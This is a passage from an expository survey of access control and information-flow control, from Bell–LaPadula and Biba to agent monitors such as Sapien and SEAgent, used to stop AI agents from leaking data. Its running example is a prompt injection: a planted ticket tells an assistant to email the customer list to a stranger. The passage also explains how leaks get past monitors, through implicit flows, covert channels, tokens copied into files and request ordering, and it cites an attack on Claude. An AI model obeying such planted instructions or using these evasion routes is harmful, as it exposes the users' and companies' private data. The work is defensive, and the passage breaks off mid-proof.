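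Abadi and Fournet's system prevents this by reducing the program's rights as soon as the plug-in runs. If *C* is the set of rights the program currently has, and *S*(*f*) is the set that an administrator allows for a piece of code *f*, then running *f* changes the current rights to

*C* ∩ *S*(*f*).

The plug-in has no right to delete the password file, so the program loses that right and doesn't regain it when the plug-in returns. A programmer who has checked the returned name can explicitly restore the lost rights.

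If the software company treated a stranger's ticket like a plug-in, the assistant would read the ticket and then keep only the rights the company gives to strangers. The planted instruction couldn't make it open the customer list, but the assistant also couldn't open the design notes it needs to rank the bug reports unless someone restored that right. Similarly, Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann found that history-based control of programs is safe where stack inspection isn't, but may stop authorised code from running.

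### Kirin and Android permissions

In 2009, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted during installation, and the user could accept them all or not install the app. That year, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel described a program called Kirin in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*. During installation, Kirin automatically compared the app's requests with nine rules and could refuse to install the app if any rule matched.

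Seven of the nine rules forbade a set of two or three permissions. These are three of them:

| Forbidden together | What an app could do with them |
|---|---|
| Read the phone's state, record audio, use the internet | Notice a call, record it and send the recording out |
| Read the precise location, use the internet, start when the phone starts | Track the owner continuously |
| Receive text messages, write text messages | Tamper with incoming messages |

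The first rule has the same form as the software company's. A voice recorder can request permission to record audio without requesting internet access, and a music-recognition app can request both as long as it doesn't also request permission to read the phone's state. Kirin can enforce such a rule because it examines the complete list of requested permissions before Android grants any of them, like an authorization server that refuses to issue three scopes together.

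Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel tried the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store. The rules flagged ten. Five of these had dangerous functions and called for great caution, while the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions, judging by their descriptions. So half of the warnings were false alarms, but they affected only 1.6% of the apps tested.

That is a low rate for such simple rules. But the sample was made up of popular apps, not known malware, so the test is much better evidence of how often Kirin would bother users than of how many malicious apps it would catch. An attacker who knew the rules could also split the permissions between two apps that pass data to each other.

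Android didn't adopt Kirin's rules. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have asked while running for sensitive permissions such as location and the microphone, and the user answers each request separately. Android grants internet access at installation without asking. So a user can deny an app the microphone, but can't allow microphone use on the condition that the app stays offline.

Malware detectors still use permission sets as one signal among many. Enck and other researchers moved on to TaintDroid, which tracks private data through a running app. A list of requested permissions can show that an app *could* send out a recording, but not whether it does.

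### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Many early tools for controlling AI agents also worked by testing tool calls against rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) places AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent in this group. It proposes adding a monitor that checks the whole sequence of calls against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid sending mail to an outside address within an hour of reading a private file. The monitor, MonPoly, already existed for other kinds of software, so a company wouldn't need to write a new one for each agent.

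*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related system, Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the results of past tool calls but not of the current one. This limit is hard to avoid because a monitor cannot check a ticket's contents for an attack until the assistant has opened it. The rule therefore has to restrict what the assistant does afterwards.

The system that Tiffany and colleagues built, Sapien, writes its rules as regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text. Here each symbol stands for a tool call. A dot means "followed by", a plus sign between two calls means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". One of their examples is very close to the rule this question began with:

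```
read_inbox + read_calendar    # one or the other
```

This permits one call, to either the inbox or the calendar. In the same notation, the software company could write its own rule as

```
(read_files + read_tickets)*
+ (read_files + send_mail)*
+ (read_tickets + send_mail)*
```

Each line allows any number of calls to one pair of tools, in any order. The engine tracks which lines still fit what the assistant has done. After the assistant reads a ticket, the first and third lines remain. After it also reads a file, only the first remains. That line doesn't include `send_mail`, so the engine refuses the planted instruction's last step.

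Tiffany and colleagues instead use the notation to write a policy for each request. For "rank the new bug reports", a good policy would leave out `send_mail`, which would stop the theft without a combination rule. A combination rule is more useful for a request as vague as "handle my inbox", and the company could run its own fixed rule alongside the generated policy.

Some tasks also have details that are known only after the agent starts work. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, Tiffany and colleagues leave a gap in the policy and fill it once the agent has fetched the page. This is reasonable if only the user can edit the list. But a stranger who can edit it can write part of the policy, so a fixed rule from the company would be a useful backstop in that case.

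Generating a policy takes much longer than checking a tool call against it. On Toolathlon, the benchmark with longer tasks, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without any policy. Writing the policy took 148 of the 679 seconds, while an exact check of a tool call took less than a millisecond. A fixed combination rule would avoid nearly all of this delay because nobody would have to rewrite it for each task.

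Agents could also work around refusals more easily on some tasks than on others. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 refused calls, mostly because the policy had blocked an action the task required. A combination rule would probably block required actions more often. If an employee asks the assistant to read a ticket, consult a private document and reply to the customer, there is no other way to send the reply.

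On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that the policies failed to rule out depended on meaning. In most of these, the attacker's material was in content that the agent was allowed to produce, such as the text of an email. A rule over tool calls that permits an email can't reliably detect a private file's contents in it. Tiffany and colleagues let a second language model judge such content, but their security test assumes that an attacker can fool that model.

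### Permissions held and permissions used

The mechanisms differ most in whether they limit what someone holds or what someone uses:

| Mechanism | Restricts | When it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Static role exclusion | Permissions held | When an administrator assigns a role |
| Dynamic role exclusion | Permissions held at one time in a session | When a user activates a role |
| Separation of duty with a history | Permissions used on one task | At each step |
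| Chinese Wall | Permissions used, by what the person has read | At each read or write |
| Deeds | Permissions used | At each request |
| Abadi and Fournet's system | Permissions held, which shrink as code runs | Whenever code runs |
| Kirin | Permissions held | At installation |
| Sequence rules for agents | Permissions used | At each tool call |

A limit on the permissions a program holds is easier to trust, because an auditor can read the list before the program starts, and the program can't do anything that isn't on it. The software company could run three assistants, each with a different pair of scopes, without a monitor, as long as the assistants couldn't exchange data. But employees would again have to choose a pair in advance.

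A limit on which permissions the assistant uses avoids that choice, so it suits a general-purpose assistant better. But the company has to trust the monitor completely, because the assistant already holds all the permissions it needs for the theft.

Both kinds of rule also block work that would leak no private information. An assistant that has read a ticket and a design note might try to send a customer only "Thank you, we are looking into it." Kirin would reject the assistant for its permissions, and a sequence rule would block the message because of the order of the calls, although the message contains nothing from the design note. Of these mechanisms, the Chinese Wall's write rule comes closest to checking where information could go, since it compares the source of what a person has read with the place they want to write.

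## How does mandatory access control link reading to sending?

*Mandatory access control* puts labels on programs, files and destinations, and uses them to limit where a program may write, based on what it may read. Most of it comes from military computing in the 1970s, but the problem it addresses is more general. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes that problem for ordinary commercial software.

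### The confinement problem

Lampson considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from opening other files, but the service must read the data it works on, and its owner may have written it to leak that data. The *confinement problem* is how to prevent this. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike wrong answers from the service. The software company has the same problem with its assistant, except that a stranger's ticket can cause the assistant to leak the company's data without any help from the assistant's developer.

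An administrator can easily stop the service from leaking data to its owner's directory or to another of the owner's programs by withholding both permissions. But the service might also create a temporary file and give the service's owner access. Lampson thinks forbidding temporary files is unreasonable because ordinary computing needs them.

Even permission to read can be enough to send data. Suppose the system never lets one program read a file while another has it open for writing. The service can then signal a 1 by holding a file open for reading and a 0 by leaving it closed, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files as clocks, the service can send any message one bit at a time.

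Lampson's simplest remedy for leaks is to require that a program keep no memory between calls and never call another program. This is impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. Under a looser rule, a confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program not to leak or if the system confines it too. The restriction then applies to every untrusted program the data might reach, while a permission list covers one program at a time.

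### Discretionary and mandatory control

The temporary-file leak works because the service can decide who may read a file it created. This is *discretionary* access control. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* quotes the classic definition, in which a file's creator has unquestioned authority to let others use it. Under *mandatory* access control, the system applies its rules regardless of what the creator wants.

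OAuth is discretionary, since the resource owner decides what access to give a client. A permission boundary is mandatory for the people under it. Zhang can't waive the boundary that María wrote, but the boundary still applies to each action separately. To prevent leaks, the mandatory rules also have to connect reading with writing.

### No read up, no write down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published the best-known rules of this kind in the 1970s. Every file has a classification, such as public or secret, and every *subject* (a user or a program acting for one) has a clearance on the same scale. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, state the two rules:

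- **Simple security property:** a subject may read only files at or below its clearance.
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"): a subject may write only to files at or above its clearance.

People often call these "no read up" and "no write down". Write *L* for the level of a subject or file. If a subject *s* reads file *a* and writes file *b*, the rules require

*L*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*b*).

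It follows that *L*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*b*), whatever the clearance of *s*. No subject can both read a secret file and write to a public one, though each is open to somebody:

| Clearance | Read public | Read secret | Write public | Write secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Secret | yes | yes | no | yes |

So "no write down" forbids combining two capabilities, reading high and writing low. With fixed clearances, it works much like static role exclusion, because an administrator has to choose in advance which of the two to grant each subject.

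The rules also cover chains of subjects. If one program copies *a* into *b* and a second copies *b* into *c*, then *L*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*b*) ≤ *L*(*c*), so the data still can't reach a lower level. A monitor that watches only one agent can't guarantee this when another agent picks up the first one's files. For this reason, Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, presents the Bell–LaPadula model as a way to enforce an information-flow policy, using a theory of information flow that Dorothy Denning had supplied.

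### Integrity

Nothing in these rules stops a program with public clearance from overwriting a secret file with rubbish, since that is a write up. Kenneth Biba dealt with this later in the 1970s by turning the rules upside down. Each subject and file gets an integrity level *I*, which records how far to trust it. A subject may read only at or above its own level and write only at or below it:

*I*(*a*) ≥ *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*b*).

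Biba's rule prevents untrusted material from influencing anything more trusted. It covers the case that Willison's trifecta leaves out, an agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can delete the production database. The reports have low integrity and the database has high integrity, so no subject may both read the reports and write to the database.

Taken strictly, the rule also stops a trusted assistant from opening a ticket. Biba described a milder version, the low-water mark, in which the assistant may read the ticket but its integrity level then drops to the ticket's level.

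### Labels that move

A system can handle secrecy in the same way, by raising a subject's level when it reads something secret. Such labels are called *floating labels*. When a subject with secrecy *S* and integrity *I* reads a file *o*, they become

*S* := max(*S*, *S*(*o*)) and *I* := min(*I*, *I*(*o*)).

In the *Multics Security Model*, a design document for an early time-sharing system, a label stays fixed once set unless someone with special privilege changes it or the object is returned to the system. McLean (1987) points out that the Bell–LaPadula model doesn't require fixed labels, and argues that a model that never let them change would be too restrictive. But some label changes leave secrets unprotected. McLean's "System Z" responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting access, which exposes every secret even though every state satisfies both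 rules. Floating labels avoid this because a subject's secrecy can only rise and its integrity can only fall, and either change can only reduce where it may write.

Suppose the software company labels its private files private and trusted, its tickets public and untrusted, and any outside mailbox public. The assistant is labeled public and trusted when it starts a session.

1. It reads the new tickets, one of which contains the planted instruction. Its integrity falls to untrusted.
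2. It obeys the instruction and opens the customer list. Its secrecy rises to private.
3. It tries to mail the list to the stranger. Its secrecy is above the mailbox's, so the system refuses.

The secrecy label alone was enough to stop the theft. Unfortunately it also stops the assistant from mailing a customer their own contract. If the company relies on integrity instead, and lets only trusted subjects send mail, the assistant can't reply to the person who filed a ticket. To keep both jobs, the company has to refuse outside mail only when both labels are at their worst:

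| Labels | Outside mail the company might want | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule | Refuse only if both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | A general announcement | allow | allow | allow |
| Public, untrusted | A reply to a ticket | allow | refuse | allow |
| Private, trusted | A customer's contract | refuse | allow | allow |
| Private, untrusted | None (this is the theft) | refuse | refuse | refuse |

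The secrecy rule allows the reply in the second row because an assistant that has read only tickets has nothing private to send. The last column is the earlier four-state rule against theft, with the states written as labels. Ranking bug reports against design notes also ends in the bottom row, but the ranking isn't outside mail because it goes to an employee who may see private material.

Labels are more useful here than a record of past tool calls. Anything the assistant saves gets the assistant's current labels, and a later session that opens a saved note gets those labels too. Destinations also have labels, so the system can allow mail to a colleague while blocking mail to a stranger.

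### What SELinux can express

SELinux, which the US National Security Agency first released in 2000, adds mandatory access control to Linux. Its main mechanism, *type enforcement*, gives each running program a domain and each file or network port a type. A policy lists what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses everything else. This policy also works by granting permissions, so if a domain may read private files and connect to a mail server, a program in that domain may do both in one run.

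The policy's author can, however, make sure that no such domain exists:

```
neverallow { domain -reads_private } private_t:file read;
neverallow reads_private smtp_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

The first line restricts reading private files to domains in the group `reads_private`. The second forbids those domains to connect to the mail port. The policy compiler rejects any policy that breaks either line. Together, the lines forbid a domain to hold both permissions, but the rule doesn't depend on what a program has done. It also misses chains in which one domain reads a file and passes the contents to another that sends mail.

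Reading a file doesn't change a program's domain. The company could imitate floating labels with one domain for each state and no way back, but a program would have to switch domains before each read that changed its labels. The kernel also sees little of what an agent does. Tickets and contracts may reach the same process over similar encrypted connections, so a rule that separates them has to work where the individual tool calls are visible. (SELinux has an optional multilevel mode with Bell–LaPadula rules, which has the same difficulty.)

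### The dispute over object capabilities

In an object-capability system, a program can act only on things it holds an unforgeable reference to. In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified machine of this kind can't enforce "no write down". Miller and colleagues explain the argument using two subjects, Alice with low clearance and Bob with high clearance, and two areas of memory, Low and High. A trusted program hands out references according to the two rules, so Alice can write to Low, and Bob can read Low but not write to it.

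1. Alice stores her reference for writing to Low inside Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low, as he may, and obtains the reference.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses Alice's reference to write it into Low.

The trusted program made no mistake. The rule failed because Alice could pass on a permission through a channel meant for data.

Miller and colleagues reply that most object-capability systems keep data and references apart. KeyKOS, one such operating system, has separate permissions for reading data and fetching references. The trusted program can therefore let Bob read data from Low without letting him fetch references from it, so the attack fails at the second step. They say this still fits Boebert's definition of an unmodified machine, since references remain the only means of control. They also cite a formal proof that separate controls on data and references are enough.

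Miller and Shapiro give the example of a "data diode" made of two objects that share one variable. The low-clearance program gets the object that writes integers to the variable, and the high-clearance program gets the object that reads them. Neither object passes references, so information moves only upward.

In a message that Frantz (2015) quotes in the mailing-list thread *Capability Myths Demolished*, Jerry Leichter objected that replies like this answer criticism of the model by extending it. The objection has some force against a machine that stores references as ordinary data, because its designers would have to separate references from data, but little against KeyKOS, which already did so.

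Boebert was therefore right about systems in which a permission can be passed as data, but wrong to generalise to all object-capability systems. In 2003 he described the 1984 paper as an offhand remark. His attack still matters for OAuth because an access token is usually a string. If the assistant could see its mail token, a planted ticket could make it copy the token into a file, and a session barred from sending mail could read it from that file. The host should therefore keep tokens out of the context window.

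Miller and Shapiro's reply leaves out covert channels and covers only programs that the customer starts with references the customer chooses. A service that is already running may have connections nobody knows about.

The dispute also concerned fixed clearances, but object capabilities can handle changing ones. Miller and Shapiro describe David Redell's 1974 Caretaker, an object that forwards messages to another object until the Caretaker's creator cuts it off. The company could give the assistant access to files, tickets and mail only through such forwarders. The forwarders would record what the assistant had used, which references alone don't do, and cut off mail once it had used both files and tickets.

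### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control to an agent's tool calls. Its system, SEAgent, gives each tool five labels. Three record whether the operation acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. The other two record whether the result is personal or general, and whether it is trusted or "unfiltered". Databases and other agents also get labels.

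As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. Before each tool call it searches the graph for forbidden paths. The tests used four rules:

| Source | Blocked destination | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered external content | Tools of moderate or high sensitivity that write or execute | Biba |
| Highly sensitive personal data | The email tool | Bell–LaPadula |
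| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity | Biba |
| An unverified agent | Any tool above low sensitivity | Biba |

The last rule also applies when an agent acts through an intermediary. In one demonstration, a web-search agent from an unverified source told a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent had permission to open it, but SEAgent detected the path from the search agent to the lock and blocked the action.

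Each rule forbids a pair, so the second would stop the software company's assistant from mailing a contract if the company had labelled contracts as highly sensitive personal data. The notation seems to allow longer paths, in which case the company could write its own rule:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B -> * -> tool:send_email
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.privacy=="PERSONAL"
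```

A second rule with the first two tools swapped would cover the other order.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
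| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

The zeros are less surprising than they look because every data theft in InjecAgent uses an email tool, which the second rule specifically covers. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, and none of these rules covers a web fetch labelled as an external read, even after the agent has read personal data. The leaks through image addresses and followed links described earlier would probably have got past these rules. The results show that the mechanism reliably enforces its rules when the labels are right, so the hard part is choosing the rules and labels.

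The rules wrongly blocked only two tasks in API-Bank, a set of 214 that Ji and colleagues rewrote so that each took a single request. Both tasks used three or more tools, and in each the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant an instruction there.

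Ji and colleagues also ran a test with several agents, in which the check was fast, averaging 3 to 6 milliseconds. They didn't enforce any rules in that test, so it doesn't measure the downsides of enforcing them.

### The costs of labels

Floating labels can only become more restrictive during a session. If an employee has the assistant open a contract and then a ticket, the company's combined rule blocks all outside mail for the rest of the session, even messages unrelated to either document. Resetting the labels is safe only if the assistant's memory of what it read is also erased.

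SEAgent clears both the graph and the context window after every *round*, which runs from a user's request to the final answer. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round would make a harmless request for a photo in the next look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction from the search results could stay in the context window and take effect later. When a new request depends on earlier work, a second language model picks out the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores them and adds their history back to the graph.

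This selective memory may make the agent less accurate. With it switched on, correctness on the original API-Bank tasks was 68%, against 73% for the unprotected agent, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. But on tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74% to 50%. They don't report false alarms for this test, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the memory and how much from blocked calls.

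Every working system also needs exceptions. Someone has to be able to publish a report based on secret files, so Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects" from the \*-property. The company's combined rule also makes an exception for sessions that have read nothing untrusted, which can send private data out. This is safe only if the trusted label is accurate, and one customer file with a stranger's text pasted into it would break it. SEAgent can be set to ask the user about a suspicious path, and the user can choose to always allow that path, so one careless click can create a permanent exception.

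Finally, labels control only the channels that the system recognises. Lampson used the term *covert channels* for those that nobody intended for communication. For example, a service can vary its load on the computer, and another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. According to information theory, the service can send the message reliably however faint the effect, though perhaps slowly. Lampson's remedy is to let the customer specify what an observer will see, and have the operating system produce it by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity.

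Because that can be costly, Lampson suggests that a customer who can accept some leakage might just limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a minute, a 100-kilobyte customer list would take about a year and a half to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two hours.

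## What does tracking the data add to tracking the permissions used?

Suppose an employee has the assistant rank the new tickets against a private design note, then asks it to email a customer the release notes for the latest version. The release notes are public, and the email contains nothing from the tickets or the design note. The seven-state monitor and the floating labels both still block the email because the session has already read the tickets and the design note.

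Each method keeps one record for the whole session. To allow this email and still stop the theft, the company has to know where the contents of each email came from. *Information-flow control* tracks this by putting a label on each piece of data and giving anything computed from several pieces their combined labels. It then compares the labels with the destination.

### Denning's lattice

The standard theory comes from Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every file or program variable belongs to a security class. A policy states which classes may flow into which others, written *A* → *B*, and how classes combine, written *A* ⊕ *B* and called their *join*. If a program computes a value from items of classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores it in a place of class *B*, the policy must satisfy

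*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*.

A class can be a set of marks. Denning's example has three marks, for medical, financial and criminal records. A letter that draws on someone's medical and financial records gets both marks, and may go only to places cleared for both. The join of two such classes is the union of their sets of marks.

Denning derives the rest from consistency. If *a* may flow into *b*, and *b* into *c*, then *a* must be allowed to flow into *c*, because a program could otherwise get around the restriction by going through *b*. A join must be at least as restricted as each of its parts. A policy that let a program publish *a* + *b* but not *a* would be pointless, because the program could set *b* to zero. Classes that meet these conditions form a *lattice*, in which any two classes have a least restrictive class that can hold data from both.

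In a lattice, if every operation obeys the policy, so does every sequence of operations. A system can therefore check one step at a time, which doesn't work for permissions. It works for labels because each label carries the relevant part of the data's history, so the check doesn't need a separate record of past requests. Denning describes this as separating the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. The scope `files.read` grants access to files but doesn't specify whether their contents may be disseminated.

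Even so, a lattice can't express the software company's rule. Suppose each item is marked *private*, *untrusted*, both or neither. To mail contracts and answer tickets, the company must let private data and untrusted data each flow to an outside mailbox. In a lattice, data with both marks may then flow there too. The classes that may flow to one destination always have a single largest member, just as the combinations that one grant permits do.

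The company can get around this by testing each finished email and refusing any that has both marks. In the theft, the customer list in the body is private and the stranger's address is untrusted because it came from the ticket, so the email has both marks and is refused. The release notes have neither mark, so they go out. But this test gives up Denning's guarantee about sequences, because an assistant could send private text in one email and untrusted text in the next, and each would pass.

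### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can also influence a result without being copied into it. Suppose `a` is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

At the end `b` equals `a`, although no line copies `a` into `b`. If `a` is 1, the program doesn't execute the second assignment, but `b` still reveals the secret. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, in contrast to an *explicit flow*, in which a statement transfers the data directly.

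One remedy is to label the program's current position as well as its data. While the program is inside a branch that depends on `a`, everything it writes also gets `a`'s label. Denning shows why this isn't enough when labels can change, using a program by J. S. Fenton:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| Secret `a` | `c` after the second line | `b` at the end |
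|---|---|---|
| true | false, public | true, public |
| false | true, private | false, public |

In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` with a public label. When `a` is true, the program skips the assignment to `c`, so nothing raises `c`'s label, yet the skipped assignment carries the information.

The same trick works against floating labels if the program spreads it over two sessions. The first session reads the secret and, depending on what it finds, either changes a public note or leaves it alone. An unchanged note is still public, so the second session can read it and pass on what it reveals about the secret.

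Denning's solution is to have a compiler find every variable that a branch could have changed and raise its label whether or not the branch ran. This requires the program's text, because monitoring a run doesn't reveal what the other branch would have done. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning (1977) developed a compile-time check that can prove that public results never depend on confidential input.

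Checking in advance also prevents a leak that run-time checks can create. A program could attempt a forbidden operation whenever a secret bit is 1, and the program's owner could later read the bits from the log of refusals. A monitor for an agent can leak data in the same way if an attacker can see which requests it refused.

Implicit flows are easy to produce with an assistant. A planted ticket might ask the assistant to reply "Thanks" if a certain firm is on the customer list and "Noted" if it isn't. Neither reply contains private text. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude worked similarly. Every address the model opened came from Paul's site, and only the order of the requests depended on the user's data.

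Untrusted content can also influence an action without being copied into it, which is called an implicit flow. If the ticket contains an instruction to mail the customer list to a particular customer, the assistant can take the address from the company's own records. A system that tracks only copied data then allows the message, because the private list is going to a trusted address.

Labelling whole sessions catches many of these cases. Denning notes that under the Bell–LaPadula rules with fixed labels, a process can't leak data through either kind of flow. The system doesn't need to track how the process computed its output. But the system also blocks the release notes, because it can't detect that they are unrelated to the private file.

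### TaintDroid

*Taint tracking* marks data from chosen sources and carries the mark to everything computed from it, usually along explicit flows only. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) built it into Android to monitor what apps did with private data once they had permission to read it.

The sources included the phone's location, camera, microphone, address book and identifying numbers, and the sink was the network. Each variable had room for 32 different marks. If an app computed *x* from *y* and *z*, TaintDroid updated the set of marks τ by Denning's join:

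τ(*x*) ← τ(*y*) ∪ τ(*z*).

Earlier systems that tracked every machine instruction ran 2 to 20 times slower than normal, which is too slow for a phone. Enck and colleagues saved time by tracking some data more coarsely:

| Where the data is | What carries the marks |
|---|---|
| Inside an app | Each variable, with one set of marks per array |
| In a message between apps | The whole message |
| In a system routine that TaintDroid can't look inside | The routine's result |
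| In storage | The whole file |

A processor-heavy test ran 14% slower and used 4.4% more memory. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014), the journal version of the paper, reports a 32% slowdown on a later version of Android with a just-in-time compiler. The researchers noticed almost no delay in ordinary use.

The researchers started with 1,100 popular free apps, 358 of which asked for internet access together with access to the location, camera or microphone. They picked 30 of those 358 at random and used them by hand for a little over 100 minutes. The apps made 1,130 network connections, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them. The researchers judged 37 of the flagged connections clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking, and seven sent the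 phone's unique ID to their makers' servers without disclosing it.

A rule against combining internet access with any of those three permissions would have rejected all 30 apps, and about a third of the 1,100. TaintDroid tracked the data, so it could distinguish the fifteen apps that sent locations to advertisers from three that sent them only when the user asked for local content. A person still had to decide which flows were legitimate, because the marks recorded what the data was, not whether the user wanted to send it.

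A 2012 retest covered 18 of the apps, since ten had left the store and two crashed. Eight of the 18 had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers in 2010, and three still did. Five apps that had not improperly sent the phone's ID in 2010 did so in 2012.

Every flagged connection that the researchers checked contained marked data, but they had switched off tracking for one source, the number that identifies a mobile subscriber, because it caused too many false alarms. That number begins with codes for the country and the network, which Android uses as settings in many messages. Each message had only one set of marks, so the subscriber mark spread to unrelated data in the same message, and from there to much of the system. Coarse tracking can therefore cause the false alarms that data tracking should avoid.

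TaintDroid does not track implicit flows, so a malicious app written to evade it can leak data through which branches it takes. It also loses track of data that leaves the phone and comes back, because the reply from the network arrives without marks. An agent that saves a private note through a remote tool and reads it back later would lose the marks in the same way, unless its host stored them separately.

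Enck and colleagues argue that using implicit flows to evade detection is itself a sign of malice, which other tools may be able to find in an app's code. That argument is weaker for an assistant, because its developer may be honest and the instruction to leak data may arrive in a ticket after all checks on the code are done.

### Noninterference

*Noninterference* is the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. For a program without random choices, it requires of any two runs *t* and *t*′ that

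public inputs of *t* = public inputs of *t*′ ⟹ public outputs of *t* = public outputs of *t*′.

The definition covers explicit and implicit flows alike, because it concerns only whether the output depends on the secret. Compare how different rules treat four emails to an outsider, if the company's policy is that private data must not leave and the assistant has already read a private file:

| Email | No mail after reading | Tracking of explicit flows | Noninterference |
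|---|---|---|---|
| The public release notes | refuse | allow | allow |
| The private file's text | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| "Thanks" or "Noted", depending on the file | refuse | allow | refuse |
| A figure from the file minus itself | refuse | refuse | allow |

Noninterference allows the release notes only if the decision to send them didn't depend on the file either. The last row is always zero, so it reveals nothing, but a system that only follows marks through a subtraction can't detect that.

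The last column is the most accurate, but no monitor can implement it by watching one run. One run is enough to show a violation of a rule like "never write to the network after reading a file", because that rule applies to each run separately. Noninterference is instead a hyperproperty, the term *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses for a rule about the whole set of runs that a program could produce.

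One program always outputs 0, and another outputs a secret bit that happens to be 0 on this run. Both produce the same output, so a monitor with access only to the public inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. It must either block the output from both, which interferes with the harmless program, or allow it from both, which lets the second program leak the secret.

Access to the secret doesn't help a monitor unless it also has access to what the program would have output for a different secret. The automata Schneider described have no access to that other run, so they can guarantee noninterference only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no sending mail after reading, which also blocks harmless runs.

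Some hyperproperties are easier to enforce in practice than noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and must never output all *k* of them, even over several runs. This is a combination rule whose context covers every run. A monitor could enforce it by keeping its record from one run to the next, because a violation consists of outputs that occurred. With noninterference, the run that would expose the leak may never take place.

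Someone who can rerun the program can create the missing run. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any rule whose violations can always be shown with at most *k* runs can be restated as an ordinary rule about *k* copies of the program running side by side. Checking noninterference for a program without random choices usually takes two copies. A tester gives them the same public inputs and different secrets, then compares their public outputs. One pair of runs can expose a leak, but proving that there is none requires covering every pair.

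Removing options from a program can break a hyperproperty, even though it can never break a rule about single runs. This weakens a basic assumption behind permission boundaries, that removing options is always safe. Suppose a program can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Whatever the secret is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so knowing which outputs are possible reveals nothing about it. If an administrator removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret, which breaks the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret.

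### Declassification

Strict noninterference would forbid much of the assistant's work, such as emailing a customer's contract, because the email depends on private data. The assistant therefore needs *declassification*, a deliberate, authorised relaxation of a label that lets some private information out. A login page needs it too, since "wrong password" reveals a little about the right one.

TaintDroid had no such mechanism. It flagged apps that sent the phone's ID openly, but also an app that sent a hash of the ID, a scrambled value that doesn't show the ID itself. The researchers judged the hash acceptable themselves. An automatic system would need a rule specifying exactly what an app may send.

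*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also see why each slot is busy, but it may declassify only the free and busy times.

Write *D* for the part of the private context that the agent may use in its disclosures, and α for the parts of its message that matter to the policy, such as the slots it offers and any reasons it attaches. For any two runs *t* and *t*′ with the same task, the policy requires

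*D*(private context of *t*) = *D*(private context of *t*′) ⟹ α(message in *t*) = α(message in *t*′).

In other words, if two calendars have the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer. It can break this rule without ever mentioning a reason:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
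| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is reasonable, and each message contains only a free slot. But someone who knows how the assistant chooses can tell from the offer whether the user has an interview. One message can reveal one bit if there are two slots to choose from, or three bits if there are eight. An attacker who can ask for many meetings can collect more.

### Why one run is never enough

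Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this rule at all. The proof is short:

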